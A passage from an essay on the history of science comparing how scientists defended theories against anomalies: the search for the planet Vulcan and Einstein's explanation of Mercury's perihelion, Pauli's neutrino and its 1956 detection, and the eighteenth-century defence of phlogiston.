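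In December 1859 Edmond Lescarbault, a country doctor and amateur astronomer in the village of Orgères-en-Beauce, wrote to Le Verrier. He had been looking on and off since 1837 for a small planet crossing the Sun. He said that on 26 March he had seen a small black dot move across part of the Sun, which he estimated took 1 hour and 17 minutes. He had told no one for nine months, until he read a summary of Le Verrier's calculations in a journal.

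Le Verrier went to the village unannounced, questioned the doctor and came away convinced. In January 1860 he presented the discovery to the Academy and proposed the name Vulcan. From this one sighting he calculated a nearly circular orbit 0.14 AU from the Sun, with a period of 19 days and 17 hours and a tilt of 12°10′.

That is very precise for a dot that a doctor had timed with an old clock and the pendulum he used for taking pulses. Emmanuel Liais, a French astronomer working in Brazil, said he had been studying the Sun at the same moment with a better telescope and had seen nothing unusual. Liais disliked Le Verrier, so his word was not decisive either. Sheehan and Misch looked into whether Kew Observatory, which had begun photographing the Sun in 1858, had a picture from that day, but a search of its surviving photographs found none. We still don't know what Lescarbault saw.

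Lescarbault's sighting gave a position on a date, which the perihelion had not. On Le Verrier's orbit, Vulcan would cross the Sun about three times every two years, so more transits should soon have been visible. He announced dates for them. When nothing appeared, he adjusted the orbit to fit other reports, many of them old and some undated. In 1862 a Mr Lummis in Manchester reported a transit, and two French astronomers using reports of it calculated periods of 17 days 13 hours and 19 days 22 hours. Nobody ever saw Vulcan when a transit was predicted.

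Le Verrier could believe in Vulcan without believing that one planet was the whole explanation. John Couch Adams, his rival over Neptune, wrote in 1876 that the only way to account for Mercury's motion seemed to be Le Verrier's "several minute planets" or some diffuse matter (reprinted in the *History of the Royal Astronomical Society*). Adams did not mention changing the law of gravitation.

### Two red stars at the eclipse of 1878

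Observers saw no Vulcan at the eclipses of 1860 in Spain, 1868 in India or 1869 in North America. The best claim of a sighting came from the eclipse that crossed the western United States on 29 July 1878.

James Craig Watson, director of the observatory at Ann Arbor, had already found more than twenty asteroids, so he was good at spotting unexpected objects in the sky. He set up a borrowed 4-inch telescope behind a sand dune at a railway stop in Wyoming. He had memorised the positions of the stars in a strip of sky 15 degrees long, centred on the Sun, down to the seventh magnitude, which is slightly fainter than the naked eye can usually see. His telescope lacked the engraved circles that astronomers use to read off a position, so he fitted cardboard discs and a pointer to its axes and planned to mark the discs in pencil.

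The eclipse lasted less than three minutes. South-west of the Sun, Watson found a reddish star of about magnitude 4½, a full magnitude brighter than the known star Theta Cancri, which he could see at the same time. He marked it, swept on and marked a second, brighter one. He then ran to Newcomb, who was observing nearby, to have him measure the first. Newcomb was busy measuring another object, which turned out to be an ordinary star, and by the time Watson got back to his telescope the Sun had reappeared.

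The comet hunter Lewis Swift, observing near Denver, had also seen two reddish stars close together, and he was sure that one of them was a planet. Watson thought at first that Swift's position agreed with his own, and called the agreement "peculiarly fortunate" because other observers had seen nothing. Watson then corrected errors in his positions and decided that both of his stars were planets. Swift corrected his positions too, and they no longer matched Watson's, so the two men had seen either four unknown objects or none.

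Christian Peters, a rival asteroid hunter who made enemies easily, published a critique of the cardboard on which Watson had marked his pointer's position. Watson had marked it in a hurry, in dim light or by lamplight. A slight touch could have bent the wire pointer, and looking at it from an angle would have shifted the mark. Allowing for errors of that size, Peters concluded that Watson had seen two known stars in the constellation Cancer, and most astronomers agreed. Peters's malice does not weaken his argument, because anyone could check what sort of error a pencil and a pointer would produce.

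At his next post, in Wisconsin, Watson spent several thousand dollars of his own money on a telescope in a cellar, which looked up through a long tube. He hoped to see Vulcan with it in daylight, but he died in 1880, before it was ready. His successor, Edward Holden, finished it, and nobody ever saw a star through it. Holden looked for Vulcan during an eclipse in the Pacific in 1883, found nothing and declared the matter settled.

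### Photographs, and a million faint bodies

Photographs solved the problem that had caused Watson's failure, because astronomers could take their time measuring a plate. For the 1901 eclipse in Sumatra, the Lick Observatory in California built a four-tube camera that could cover a strip 6 degrees by 36 degrees along the path of the planets, centered on the Sun. Clouds spoiled part of the result.

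For the 1905 eclipse, the observatory's director, W. W. Campbell, sent parties to Labrador, Spain and Egypt with copies of the camera. Totality reached Egypt two and a half hours after Labrador, so if a new planet had appeared on plates from both places, its movement would have given a rough orbit straight away. But there were thick clouds in Labrador, thin clouds in Spain and dust in Egypt.

In 1908 the sky was finally good enough, on Flint Island in the Pacific. Charles Perrine, who had taken part in all three campaigns, photographed 300 stars down to magnitude 9, about 16 times fainter than the naked eye can see. All of them were already known. Vulcan as Le Verrier had described it would have stayed inside the strip, because a planet orbiting at 0.14 AU with a tilt of 12 degrees never appears more than about 2 degrees above or below the Sun's path. Campbell declared the observational side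 of the problem closed.

That still left the possibility of bodies too faint for the cameras. Campbell's 1909 article, *The Closing of a Famous Astronomical Problem*, reports Perrine's estimate that about a million of them would be needed to move Mercury's perihelion by the observed amount. The figure is plausible, since the mass in the table for 0.20 AU would make a million equal bodies about 50 km across if they were as dense as Mercury.

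Splitting the planet into pieces makes each one harder to see but increases the total light they reflect. If there were a million equal pieces, each would have a hundredth of the planet's width, so it would reflect a ten-thousandth as much light and be ten magnitudes fainter. Together they would reflect a hundred times as much light as the planet. This light should appear as a glow around the Sun, and the finer the pieces, the brighter the glow should be.

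A *retreat* is a change made to a rescue after a failed search that makes the rescue harder to test. Le Verrier's ring was not a retreat, because he preferred it before anyone had searched for the matter during an eclipse. Anyone who still believed in the matter after 1908 did have to retreat, from bodies that a camera might photograph to a swarm or cloud that no camera could resolve. Later surveys have left even less room for such matter. Sheehan and Misch report that a search with NASA's STEREO spacecraft found nothing wider than 5.7 km between 0.07 and 0.21 AU from the Sun, the zone where small bodies could survive.

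In *Closing the Loop*, the philosopher George Smith argues that astronomers took Newton's law for granted and used discrepancies mainly to ask what further forces were at work. In his account this was a severe test of the law, because whatever they blamed for a discrepancy had to pass independent tests, as Neptune did and Vulcan did not. By 1908 nobody had confirmed any effect of the matter proposed inside Mercury's orbit except the one it was meant to explain.

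### Changing the exponent, or adding dust

In 1894 Asaph Hall proposed a rival explanation, that gravity departs slightly from the inverse-square law. If gravity fell off as 1/r²⁺ᵟ with a tiny δ, the perihelion of a nearly circular orbit would move forward at a rate of n · δ/2, where n is the planet's mean angular speed. Mercury's unexplained 43 arcseconds a century gives δ = 0.00000016, so Hall replaced the exponent 2 with 2.00000016.

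This explained Mercury with one very small number. But a law of gravity applies to every orbit, and the Moon goes round the Earth more than 1,300 times a century. Hall's δ predicted that the nearest point of the Moon's orbit would move forward by about 139 extra arcseconds a century, and astronomers had already measured the Moon's motion well enough to rule this out.

The German astronomer Hugo von Seeliger returned to the idea that extra matter near the Sun explained Mercury's motion. Sheehan and Misch date his proposal to 1896, and a detailed paper on it appeared in the proceedings of the Bavarian Academy in 1906. He proposed that small particles formed flattened clouds around the Sun, and linked these clouds to the *zodiacal light*, a faint glow visible near the Sun's path after dusk or before dawn. Newcomb was satisfied that this could save Newton's law.

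Sheehan and Misch call this little more than an effort to "whisk the problem under the carpet". That seems a little harsh, because the glow gave some independent reason to believe in the dust. But it did not show that there was enough dust. Seeliger needed a total mass comparable to a planet's, and he could choose how dense the clouds were and where they lay. He inferred the mass from the motion of Mercury's perihelion, which was what he wanted to explain.

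### Einstein's 43 arcseconds

In December 1907, Albert Einstein told his friend Conrad Habicht that he hoped to account for Mercury's unexplained motion with a new theory of gravity, but that so far it did not seem to work. According to MathPages' *Conquering the Perihelion*, he published a successful calculation on 18 November 1915, shortly before he arrived at the final equations of general relativity. He had used only the equations for the empty space around the Sun, which stayed the same in the final theory.

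In general relativity, mass curves space and time, and a planet's orbit turns even when nothing else pulls on it. In modern notation, the perihelion moves forward during each orbit by an angle of

6πGM / (c² · a · (1 − e²))

where c is the speed of light and e measures how elongated the orbit is. For Mercury this comes to about 0.1035 arcseconds. Over 415 orbits it adds up to 43.

Nothing in this formula can be adjusted to make it fit. Astronomers already knew the Sun's pull, the speed of light and the shape of Mercury's orbit, whereas Le Verrier and Seeliger could choose the mass of the matter they proposed and Hall could choose his exponent. Einstein did know the figure he had to match and could have kept looking if he had missed it, so the agreement was not a blind prediction.

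Relativity and a ring of matter are hard to tell apart from Mercury alone, because both add an extra pull that falls off as 1/r⁴. In relativity, the strength of that pull depends on the planet's own motion rather than on matter inside its orbit, so the two explanations predict different effects at the other planets. Matter at 0.20 AU with enough mass to account for Mercury would move the perihelion of Venus by about 3 arcseconds a century and the Earth's by about 1. General relativity gives 8.62 and 3.84, and later observations agree. At Uranus the effect of relativity is only about 0.002 arcseconds a century, so Newton's law was accurate enough for Le Verrier's work there.

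Einstein's theory also implied that starlight passing the Sun should bend by 1.7 arcseconds, twice what he had calculated in 1911. The Lick astronomers rebuilt one of their Vulcan cameras to look for the bending, but clouds blocked their view near Kiev in 1914 and their results from 1918 were inconclusive. British expeditions confirmed Einstein's figure at the eclipse of May 1919. Some astronomers were still not persuaded, and the *History of the Royal Astronomical Society* remarks that the old arguments of Le Verrier and Adams still carried weight with people who doubted the evidence from starlight.

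Most of Le Verrier's work on Mercury remained valid under general relativity. The other planets turn its orbit by almost exactly the amount he calculated. When Whitmore added the relativistic correction to the Newtonian simulation, the orbit's rate of turning rose from 524.7 to 567.6 arcseconds a century, a difference of 43.0 to one decimal place.

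## How did a particle thought undetectable turn out to exist?

The matter that Le Verrier and Seeliger proposed inside Mercury's orbit did not exist, and each failed search was evidence against it. But a search can also fail because the object is very hard to detect. In 1930 the Austrian physicist Wolfgang Pauli proposed a particle, now called the neutrino, that no instrument had detected. Four years later two other physicists calculated that no instrument ever would. Clyde Cowan and Frederick Reines detected it in 1956. Most physicists were using the idea long before then, because of evidence that did not depend on detecting the particle.

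The core claim was that energy is conserved in each individual atomic event, so the energy at the end equals the energy at the start. The anomaly came from beta decay, a form of radioactivity in which an atomic nucleus emits an electron.

### Two thirds of the energy goes missing

A nucleus that passes from one definite state to another should release a fixed amount of energy. In alpha decay, where the nucleus throws out a helium nucleus, it does. Beta decay is different, as James Chadwick found in 1914. The electrons from a single substance come out with a continuous range of energies. Charles Ellis and William Wooster of Cambridge give the figures for radium E, a form of bismuth, in *The average energy of disintegration of radium E* (1927). The electrons have anything from 40,000 electronvolts or less up to 1,050,000, and the commonest energy is about 300,000. (An electronvolt is the energy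 an electron gains when it crosses one volt.)

Many physicists thought all the electrons started with the same energy and lost some of it on the way out. Lise Meitner, for instance, thought they radiated part of it away in the strong electric field around the nucleus. Ellis and Wooster realized they could test this without knowing how the electrons lost energy. They put radium E in a calorimeter, a device that measures heat, with walls thick enough to stop the electrons and the radiation they were supposed to give off. If every nucleus released 1,050,000 electronvolts, all of that energy should have appeared as heat.

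They measured 340,000 electronvolts per decay, give or take 30,000. The average energy of the electrons in the spectrum was about 390,000, so the calorimeter had measured only the electrons' energy. About two thirds of the energy was missing. According to Brown's *The idea of the neutrino* (1978), Meitner and Wilhelm Orthmann confirmed the result with a better calorimeter, and Meitner showed that gamma rays were not carrying away the missing energy.

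Supposing that the nuclei themselves had varying energies did not help either. Pauli later pointed out that the substances before and after a beta decay each have a well-defined average lifetime, which suggests that each also has a well-defined energy.

### A new particle or a weaker law

Pauli (1930) proposed a "desperate remedy" in *Open letter to the group of radioactive people at the Gauverein meeting*, sent to a meeting of radioactivity experts in Tübingen. He suggested that the nucleus might contain light, electrically neutral particles, and that one of these might leave with the electron in each decay. The two energies would always add up to the same total, but the calorimeter would miss the neutral particle's share because the particle went straight through the walls. Pauli called it a neutron. After Chadwick's 1932 discovery of the much heavier particle that now has that name, physicists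 switched to "neutrino".

Pauli had a second reason for his proposal. Physicists then thought that nuclei consisted of protons and electrons, which would give the nitrogen-14 nucleus 14 protons and 7 electrons. Each has a spin (an intrinsic angular momentum) of ½, and an odd number of such particles cannot have a whole-number total spin, but nitrogen-14 has spin 1. Adding an odd number of neutral particles of spin ½ would allow a whole-number total. The rescue therefore addressed two anomalies until 1932, when Chadwick's neutron provided a better explanation of nitrogen-14, as a nucleus of 7 protons and 7 neutrons.

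The rescue required a new elementary particle, which was a bigger step than it now sounds. Brown writes that physicists in the 1920s believed all matter consisted of electrons and protons and found the idea of a third constituent abhorrent. Pauli admitted that his particle seemed improbable, because somebody should have seen it already. That objection was stronger against Vulcan, because observers had spent years looking for such a planet, whereas nobody had looked for a particle like Pauli's or knew how strongly it would affect an instrument.

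The Danish physicist Niels Bohr preferred to give up the core claim that energy is always conserved, suggesting that in beta decay it balances only on average over many events, much as the second law of thermodynamics holds only statistically. The idea was less radical than it now seems, since Einstein in 1910 and Walther Nernst in 1916 had also considered it, according to *Construction and Analysis of a Many-Body Neutrino model* (2009), though Einstein dropped it after three days.

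Bohr could also point to other problems with electrons in the nucleus. Quantum mechanics implies that a particle confined to a small space must have a large momentum. An electron inside a heavy nucleus would need an energy of 20 to 30 million electronvolts, whereas beta electrons typically have about one million. The electrons' magnetism should also have shown up in atomic spectra, but it did not. George Gamow marked the passages about nuclear electrons in his 1931 textbook with warning symbols. Quantum mechanics had recently overturned classical physics at the scale of the atom, so Bohr thought that the much smaller nucleus might need new laws too.

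Conservation of energy and momentum follows from the principle that the laws of physics are the same at all times and places. Bohr's answer would have meant giving up that principle too, which is why *Perspectives in High-Energy Physics* describes Pauli's outlandish particle as a conservative proposal. Earlier evidence also counted against Bohr's answer. In 1924 he and two colleagues had proposed that energy balances only on average when light scatters off electrons, and experiments on individual collisions soon refuted them. But those experiments did not involve nuclei, so energy might still balance only on average in nuclear processes.

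*Wolfgang Pauli 1900 to 1930* (2010) concludes that Pauli had probably made up his mind about energy conservation before Ellis and Wooster published. He and Bohr were each extending a recent success to a new case. Pauli relied on the success of the conservation laws, and Bohr on the success of abandoning old principles. In 1930 a fair judge could not have said which of them was right.

### The sharp end of the spectrum

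Pauli and Bohr discussed the matter in Rome in October 1931. Pauli thought the high-energy end of the electron spectrum would settle it. If an unseen particle carries away the energy the electron doesn't, no electron can have more than the full energy released, and the spectrum must end sharply at that value. If energy is conserved only on average, some electrons should exceed that value, and the spectrum should tail off gradually.

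In 1933 Ellis and Nevill Mott argued that the spectrum has a sharp upper limit, equal to the difference in energy between the nuclei before and after the decay. Bismuth-212, a product of thorium, can be used to check this because it turns into the same lead nucleus by two routes. In modern values, it can release 6.21 million electronvolts in an alpha decay and then 5.00 million in a beta decay, or 2.25 million in a beta decay and then 8.95 million in an alpha decay. Both routes add up to 11.2 million if one counts the beta decays at their upper limits and includes any gamma rays. The totals do not match if one uses the average energies of the electrons instead.

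This was a serious problem for Bohr's proposal, because a statistical law allows losses only if gains cancel them out. If some electrons have less than the full energy and none have more, there are no gains, and so, as Ellis and Mott noted, energy "is not even statistically conserved". Anyone who rejected the unseen particle now had to say that energy vanished. Pauli made the same point at the Solvay conference in Brussels in October 1933, adding that he could not see why energy should not balance in beta decay when electric charge does.

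Brown cautions that experimenters had trouble settling the upper limit. At a London conference in the autumn of 1934, Guido Beck and Kurt Sitte's theory of beta decay, which abandoned energy conservation, still got as much time as its main rival.

### How the particle changed

The Italian physicist Enrico Fermi, who had liked Pauli's idea from the start, developed that rival. By the time he used the idea, the proposed particle had changed a good deal.

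In 1930 Pauli had described a magnetic particle inside the nucleus that could pass through perhaps ten times as much material as a gamma ray. Such a particle should occasionally knock electrons out of atoms, which experimenters could look for. J. F. Carlson and Robert Oppenheimer calculated how it would collide with matter, and in 1932 they reported that there was no experimental evidence for it. At Brussels the next year, Pauli said that the idea of its magnetism no longer seemed well founded and that its mass might be zero.

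This comes close to a retreat, because a particle without magnetism has no obvious way to leave a trace. Pauli did suggest another test, measuring whether the recoiling nucleus and the electron balance each other's momentum, but he warned that it would be very difficult. In 1957 he recalled that by June 1931 he had stopped thinking of the particle as a constituent of the nucleus. Brown doubts this, because Samuel Goudsmit heard Pauli speak that month and reported a few months later that magnetic forces were supposed to hold the particle in the nucleus.

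Fermi made the larger change. He took nuclei to contain only protons and neutrons and proposed that a neutron turns into a proton by creating an electron and a neutrino at that moment, just as an atom creates the light it emits. This removed the problem of keeping electrons inside the nucleus. It also made the neutrino hypothesis far easier to test, because Fermi could now calculate how often a decay would give the electron a given energy.

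### What Fermi's theory predicted

Hadjiivanov (2018), in *Neutrino, parity violaton, V-A*, describes how Fermi modelled his equation on the quantum theory of light. For a neutrino without mass, it gives the number of electrons with kinetic energy close to T as

N(T) ∝ F · p · E · (T₀ − T)²

Here T₀ is the upper limit of the spectrum, p is the electron's momentum and E is its total energy, including the energy of its mass. F corrects for the nucleus's electrical pull on the electron. The last factor comes from the neutrino, which carries the remaining energy, T₀ − T. The number of states available to a massless particle grows with the square of its energy.

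Once experimenters have measured T₀, only the overall scale of the formula can be adjusted. Unlike Seeliger with his dust, Fermi could not adjust how much energy the neutrinos took to fit the measured curve. A neutrino with mass would make the curve drop more steeply near its upper limit. W. J. Henderson's measurements, which Ellis presented in London, pointed to a mass of zero. Physicists still use this method to look for the neutrino's mass, most recently in the KATRIN experiment in Germany.

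Fermi's theory also related the upper limit to the rate of decay. When the electrons have much more energy than the energy of their own mass, adding up the formula over all values of T gives

decay rate ∝ T₀⁵

so that doubling the energy makes the decay about 32 times faster. B. W. Sargent had already found in 1933, from measurements alone, that beta emitters with higher upper limits decay much faster. His data fell on two separate curves, which Fermi explained by the different ways in which nuclei can change during a decay. This was support from outside the original anomaly, since Ellis and Wooster's missing energy had nothing to do with lifetimes.

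More support arrived within months. If a nucleus can create an electron when a neutron turns into a proton, it should sometimes be able to create a positron, the electron's positively charged counterpart, when a proton turns into a neutron. Early in 1934 Irène Curie and Frédéric Joliot found artificial radioactive substances that emit positrons. Nobody thought that nuclei contained positrons, so this favoured the idea that the particles are created during the decay.

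In 1935 Emil Konopinski and George Uhlenbeck proposed a formula that fitted the measured spectra better than Fermi's. Many physicists preferred it for several years, until measurements with thinner samples, which slowed fewer of the electrons on their way out, supported Fermi's formula. In 1936 Gamow and Edward Teller had to add a term to Fermi's theory for decays in which the spin of the nucleus changes by one unit. The existence of the neutrino was not in dispute in either case.

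### Sixteen hundred light-years of water

Fermi's change also implied a way to detect the particle. If a nucleus can create a neutrino and an electron together, a neutrino that hits a nucleus should sometimes disappear and leave an electron or positron behind. Hans Bethe and Rudolf Peierls estimated in 1934 how often this would happen.

They wanted the *cross section*, the effective target area that a nucleus presents to a neutrino. The slower a nucleus is to create neutrinos, the less likely it should be to absorb one, so they set the cross section σ equal to some quantity A divided by the average lifetime t of the decay. A must have the units of an area multiplied by a time. The largest length that could plausibly matter was ħ/mc, about 3.9 × 10⁻¹¹ cm, and the largest time was ħ/mc², about 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ seconds (ħ is the reduced Planck constant, m the electron's mass and c the speed of light).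 This gives

σ < (ħ/mc)² · (ħ/mc²) / t

For neutrinos of 2.3 million electronvolts, they took t as three minutes, which gives a limit of about 10⁻⁴⁴ cm². *Supernova Model Discrimination with Hyper-Kamiokande* (2020) gives the same figure in its account of their letter.

A cubic centimetre of water contains about 6.7 × 10²² hydrogen nuclei. The average distance a neutrino travels before it hits one is therefore at least

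1 / (6.7 × 10²² × 10⁻⁴⁴) cm ≈ 1.5 × 10²¹ cm

which is about 1,600 light-years. A particle that got through ten times as much water as a gamma ray, as Pauli had suggested in 1930, would have gone a metre or two. Bethe and Peierls concluded that there was no practical way of ever observing the neutrino.

Bethe and Peierls derived the neutrino's tiny cross section from the lifetimes of radioactive substances. Pauli had not tailored it to explain away failed searches, which would have been the worst sort of rescue. Experimenters could use it to calculate how many neutrinos and how much water they would need, though in 1934 no source came close to supplying enough neutrinos. Bethe said much later, in an interview for Web of Stories, that he and Peierls had been right about the only way to see a neutrino but wrong that nobody would ever manage it, because they had not foreseen nuclear reactors.

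### Bohr gives way

One more experiment challenged energy conservation before the matter was settled. In 1936 the American physicist Robert Shankland reported a test of the Compton effect, in which a gamma ray bounces off an electron. If energy and momentum are conserved in every collision, the scattered ray and the electron should come out at the same moment and at matching angles. Shankland did not find the expected pairs.

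Paul Dirac, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, took the result as a reason to abandon exact conservation, and the neutrino along with it. Peierls (1936), in *Interpretation of Shankland's Experiment*, argued more carefully that the conservation laws had failed if one accepted the result and if no energy or momentum escaped in an unknown form. Pauli had dropped the second condition to explain beta decay. Here the first condition failed, because when J. C. Jacobsen in Copenhagen and others repeated the experiment, they found the pairs.

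Bohr withdrew his doubts about "the strict validity of the conservation laws" in a short letter published the same year, and Brown credits Fermi's theory with changing Bohr's mind. Nobody had yet detected a neutrino. Bohr conceded because the theory built on it agreed with more and more measurements, while his own proposal had led to nothing comparable.

*Neutrinos and Particle Physics Models* (2019) quotes H. R. Crane's 1948 remark that not every physicist would say they believed in the neutrino, but hardly any worked without using it. Four years later, George Rodeback and James Allen carried out a clean version of the momentum test with argon-37, whose nucleus captures one of its own electrons and should then emit only a neutrino. If so, every nucleus should recoil at the same speed, and the speeds they measured agreed with this.

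### Catching it at a reactor

A nuclear reactor produces radioactive fragments that undergo beta decay in enormous numbers. About ten metres from a large one, roughly 10¹³ neutrinos pass through each square centimetre every second. A tonne of water has about 6.7 × 10²⁸ hydrogen nuclei, so even at Bethe and Peierls's limit of 10⁻⁴⁴ cm² it should give

10¹³ × 10⁻⁴⁴ × 6.7 × 10²⁸ ≈ 0.007 reactions a second

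or about 24 an hour. Only some of the neutrinos have enough energy to react, and no detector catches every reaction, but an experiment was now possible.

Cowan and Reines, who worked at the Los Alamos laboratory, made a first attempt at the Hanford reactor in Washington State in 1953 and found a hint of a signal among a great many false ones. They then moved to the stronger reactor at Savannah River in South Carolina. The reaction they wanted was

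antineutrino + proton → neutron + positron

Physicists now call the particle emitted with the electron in beta decay an antineutrino. The protons were the hydrogen nuclei in two flat tanks of water, set between three larger tanks of a liquid that flashes when gamma rays hit it.

The positron meets an electron almost immediately, and the two turn into a pair of gamma rays that fly off in opposite directions, causing a flash in the tank above and another in the tank below. The neutron wanders through the water for a few microseconds until a cadmium nucleus absorbs it. Cowan and Reines had dissolved a cadmium salt in the water because cadmium gives off a burst of gamma rays when it absorbs a neutron. These rays cause a second pair of flashes. Very little else produces two flashes at once and then two more a few microseconds later.

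They counted about three such events an hour that depended on the reactor running, which agreed, within the uncertainties, with the rate physicists had calculated from Fermi's theory. When they replaced part of the water with heavy water, which has fewer ordinary hydrogen nuclei, the rate fell, as expected if protons were the target. In June 1956 they telegraphed the news to Pauli, who had waited almost 26 years. He replied, "Everything comes to him who knows how to wait," according to CERN's *December 1930*.

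## How did chemists defend phlogiston, and why did it fail?

Pauli defended energy conservation by proposing an undetected particle, and other evidence soon supported his proposal. Eighteenth-century chemists also relied on a substance that nobody had isolated, phlogiston, but its existence was the core claim of their theory. They defended it for some thirty years despite evidence against it from their own weighings.

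The German physician Georg Ernst Stahl gave the theory its classic form around 1700. He held that everything combustible contains phlogiston and releases it on burning. Metals contain it too. Many metals, when heated in air, turn into a dull powder that chemists then called a calx and now call an oxide. Stahl thought that the metal had lost its phlogiston, so that

metal = calx + phlogiston

### What phlogiston explained

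The theory correctly treated burning and the formation of a calx as the same process. It also made sense of smelting. Heating a calx with charcoal gives back the metal, and Stahl took charcoal to be nearly pure phlogiston because it burns away almost completely. When he melted tin, an ash formed on its surface, and he could turn the ash back into tin by stirring in oil, pitch or animal fat, which have little in common except that they burn. He also made sulphur, which burns, by combining charcoal with vitriolic acid (sulphuric acid), which doesn't. Something that made charcoal burn seemed to have passed into the acid.

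In modern terms, Stahl had the direction reversed. A substance he thought was losing phlogiston is gaining oxygen, and charcoal restores a metal by removing oxygen. The theory therefore worked well except in explaining changes in weight.

If a metal loses phlogiston when it turns to calx, the calx should weigh less than the metal, or the same if phlogiston weighs nothing. In fact it weighs more. A hundred grams of tin give about 127 grams of calx. Chemists knew of such gains before Stahl, and in 1630 Jean Rey had attributed them to air, but few people read him. No rival theory explained as much as Stahl's, so for decades the anomaly did little to weaken support for it.

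Phlogiston theory predicts a loss of weight only if phlogiston does not make things lighter and the metal takes up nothing else. Early defenders dropped the first assumption, and later ones dropped the second.

### Lighter than air, or lighter than nothing

Some chemists gave phlogiston a negative weight, or "absolute levity". Gabriel-François Venel proposed this in France around 1760, J. P. Chardenon argued for a version of it in 1764, and Joseph Black taught it at Edinburgh for about fifteen years. One critic remarked that every astronomer and physicist who believed in universal gravitation would be against Chardenon.

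People often attribute the same idea to Louis Bernard Guyton de Morveau, a lawyer and chemist in Dijon who in 1772 was the first to show clearly that metals in general gain weight, but his explanation was different. His *Dissertation sur le phlogistique* gave phlogiston an ordinary weight but made it less dense than air, so that it acted as a float. He put two 573-grain lead cubes in each pan of a balance and slipped a 6-grain strip of cork between one pair. In air, the pan with the cork sank. Under water it rose, and he needed 28 grains to level the balance. If phlogiston is to air as cork is to water, a metal would weigh about a twentieth less than its calx.

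The analogy fails because the buoyancy of air is too small. The cork lifts the lead because it adds a good deal of volume, but air can buoy up an object only by the weight of the air it displaces. For a lump of lead, that is about one part in 9,000 of its weight, so the effect Guyton proposed was more than 400 times too large. Chemists already knew the densities needed to calculate this.

Absolute levity avoids that objection but conflicts with fairly strong evidence that already existed. Newton had timed pendulums loaded with gold, lead, glass, sand, wood and other materials, and found that weight was proportional to mass to within about one part in a thousand. Wood was supposedly full of phlogiston and sand free of it, so absolute levity should have made them swing at different rates.

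Then in 1774 the French chemist Antoine Lavoisier showed that a metal heated in a closed vessel absorbs air, and that the absorbed air weighs about as much as the metal gains. This explained the weight gain without levity, the supposed negative weight of phlogiston. Black quietly dropped the idea by the early 1780s. Friedrich Gren revived it in Germany in 1788, but only by denying that solids can contain air, and he gave up that version in 1790 after a physicist objected.

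### Phlogiston as a gas

In 1766 the English chemist Henry Cavendish dissolved metals in dilute acids and collected "inflammable air", now called hydrogen. He thought it was the metals' phlogiston, released unchanged. The gas was 7 to 11 times lighter than common air but still had weight, so on this view a metal should weigh more than its calx.

Defenders therefore had to accept that metals take something up as they lose phlogiston. In 1774 Joseph Priestley, the most prolific discoverer of gases of the time, heated red lead (a calx of lead), drove out a gas and a little water, and concluded that these had caused the extra weight. In 1782 the Irish chemist Richard Kirwan argued that phlogiston was inflammable air, while agreeing that metals absorb air as they lose it. The concession was sensible, but it meant the gain in weight was no longer evidence for or against phlogiston.

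But Kirwan's identification was easy to test. If it was right, a calx heated in inflammable air should absorb the gas and turn into metal. In an experiment published in 1783, Priestley put red lead in a vessel of inflammable air standing over water and heated it with a large burning lens. Lead appeared, and nearly all of the gas vanished. The philosopher Hasok Chang writes in *The Hidden History of Phlogiston* that Alan Musgrave considers this a stunning success for a prediction made in advance, and that Musgrave thinks phlogiston was, in Lakatos's sense, a progressive programme up to that point.

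Priestley's experiment was a real success for phlogiston, but weighing the lead would have ruined it. In modern figures, 100 grams of red lead absorb about 1.2 grams of hydrogen, so if nothing else happened, the resulting lead should weigh 101.2 grams. It weighs about 90.7 grams. The other 10.5 grams are water, which Priestley could not notice because it mixed with the water below.

Cavendish provided the clue. In 1781 he had exploded inflammable air with "dephlogisticated air", Priestley's name for oxygen, and obtained water with no loss of weight. His assistant told Lavoisier about it in June 1783. Lavoisier concluded that water was a compound of the two gases, and that oxygen from Priestley's calx had combined with the inflammable air. Priestley repeated his calx experiment over mercury and found the water. The Swedish chemist Carl Wilhelm Scheele had missed the water in the same way a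 few years earlier. He burned inflammable air over water, could not find the product, and decided that it had turned into heat and escaped through the glass.

Chang points out that Lavoisier had not predicted any of this. His theory led him to expect an acid from burning inflammable air, and he had failed to find one in 1777 and again in 1781–82. His account of water was itself a repair made after an unexpected result.

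### Cavendish puts water into the gases

Cavendish's own explanation, published in 1784, was the cleverest of the rescues. He kept water as the basic substance and made the gases out of it:

inflammable air = water + phlogiston

dephlogisticated air = water − phlogiston

In Cavendish's account, when inflammable air and dephlogisticated air explode together, the phlogiston in the first makes up for what the second lacks, and only water remains. A metal heated in dephlogisticated air gives up its phlogiston to the gas, which turns into water and stays in the calx. This explains why the calx weighs more than the metal, provided that phlogiston weighs next to nothing. It also explains why steam passed over hot iron yields inflammable air and leaves a calx, a result that Lavoisier's side counted as evidence for their own theory. Cavendish thought it would be "very difficult to determine by experiment"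 which side was right, and stayed with phlogiston.

He was correct about calces and water. According to the phlogiston theory, if a chemist heated the calx of mercury to look for the water inside, the water would give its phlogiston back to the mercury and come out as dephlogisticated air, so both theories predict the same gas.

The theory ran into trouble with acids. In 1785 Cavendish passed electric sparks through a mixture of dephlogisticated air and "phlogisticated air" (nitrogen) and obtained what he called nitrous acid, now nitric acid. He needed both gases. He held that nitrogen was the acid combined with phlogiston, and he gave two accounts of what the dephlogisticated air did. It might take the phlogiston and become water, as he thought it did when a metal formed a calx. Or it might join the nitrogen without forming water, which he said was equivalent to removing phlogiston. The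 second account doesn't fit his theory of water, in which dephlogisticated air is water short of phlogiston. He noted that the acid would be more dilute on the first account, so weighing might have helped to decide. Cavendish was among the best weighers in Europe, but here he measured only volumes, and he always had a watery solution in the tube.

Chang finds Cavendish's mature theory free of contradictions, which seems right if one leaves out the acids. Early in 1787 Kirwan wrote to Guyton, who by then had sided with Lavoisier, that Cavendish had given up phlogiston. Guyton announced this in print, though Cavendish did not publicly renounce the theory himself.

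### Kirwan lays down his arms

In his *Essay on Phlogiston* (1787), Kirwan still identified phlogiston with inflammable air and held that metals, sulphur, phosphorus and charcoal all contained it. He said that when a metal turned to calx, the air it absorbed combined with this phlogiston to form "fixed air" (carbon dioxide), which remained in the calx. He also held that at high temperatures the same two gases could form water instead.

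This was testable, because it implied that calces should give off fixed air. Some did, but the calx of mercury and red lead gave off dephlogisticated air, and Kirwan had to treat both as exceptions. Cavendish had already argued in 1784 that the fixed air was contamination from the fire or the atmosphere. Kirwan answered that experiments in closed vessels were difficult and gave much the same results as those in open ones, which was a poor answer to a charge of contamination.

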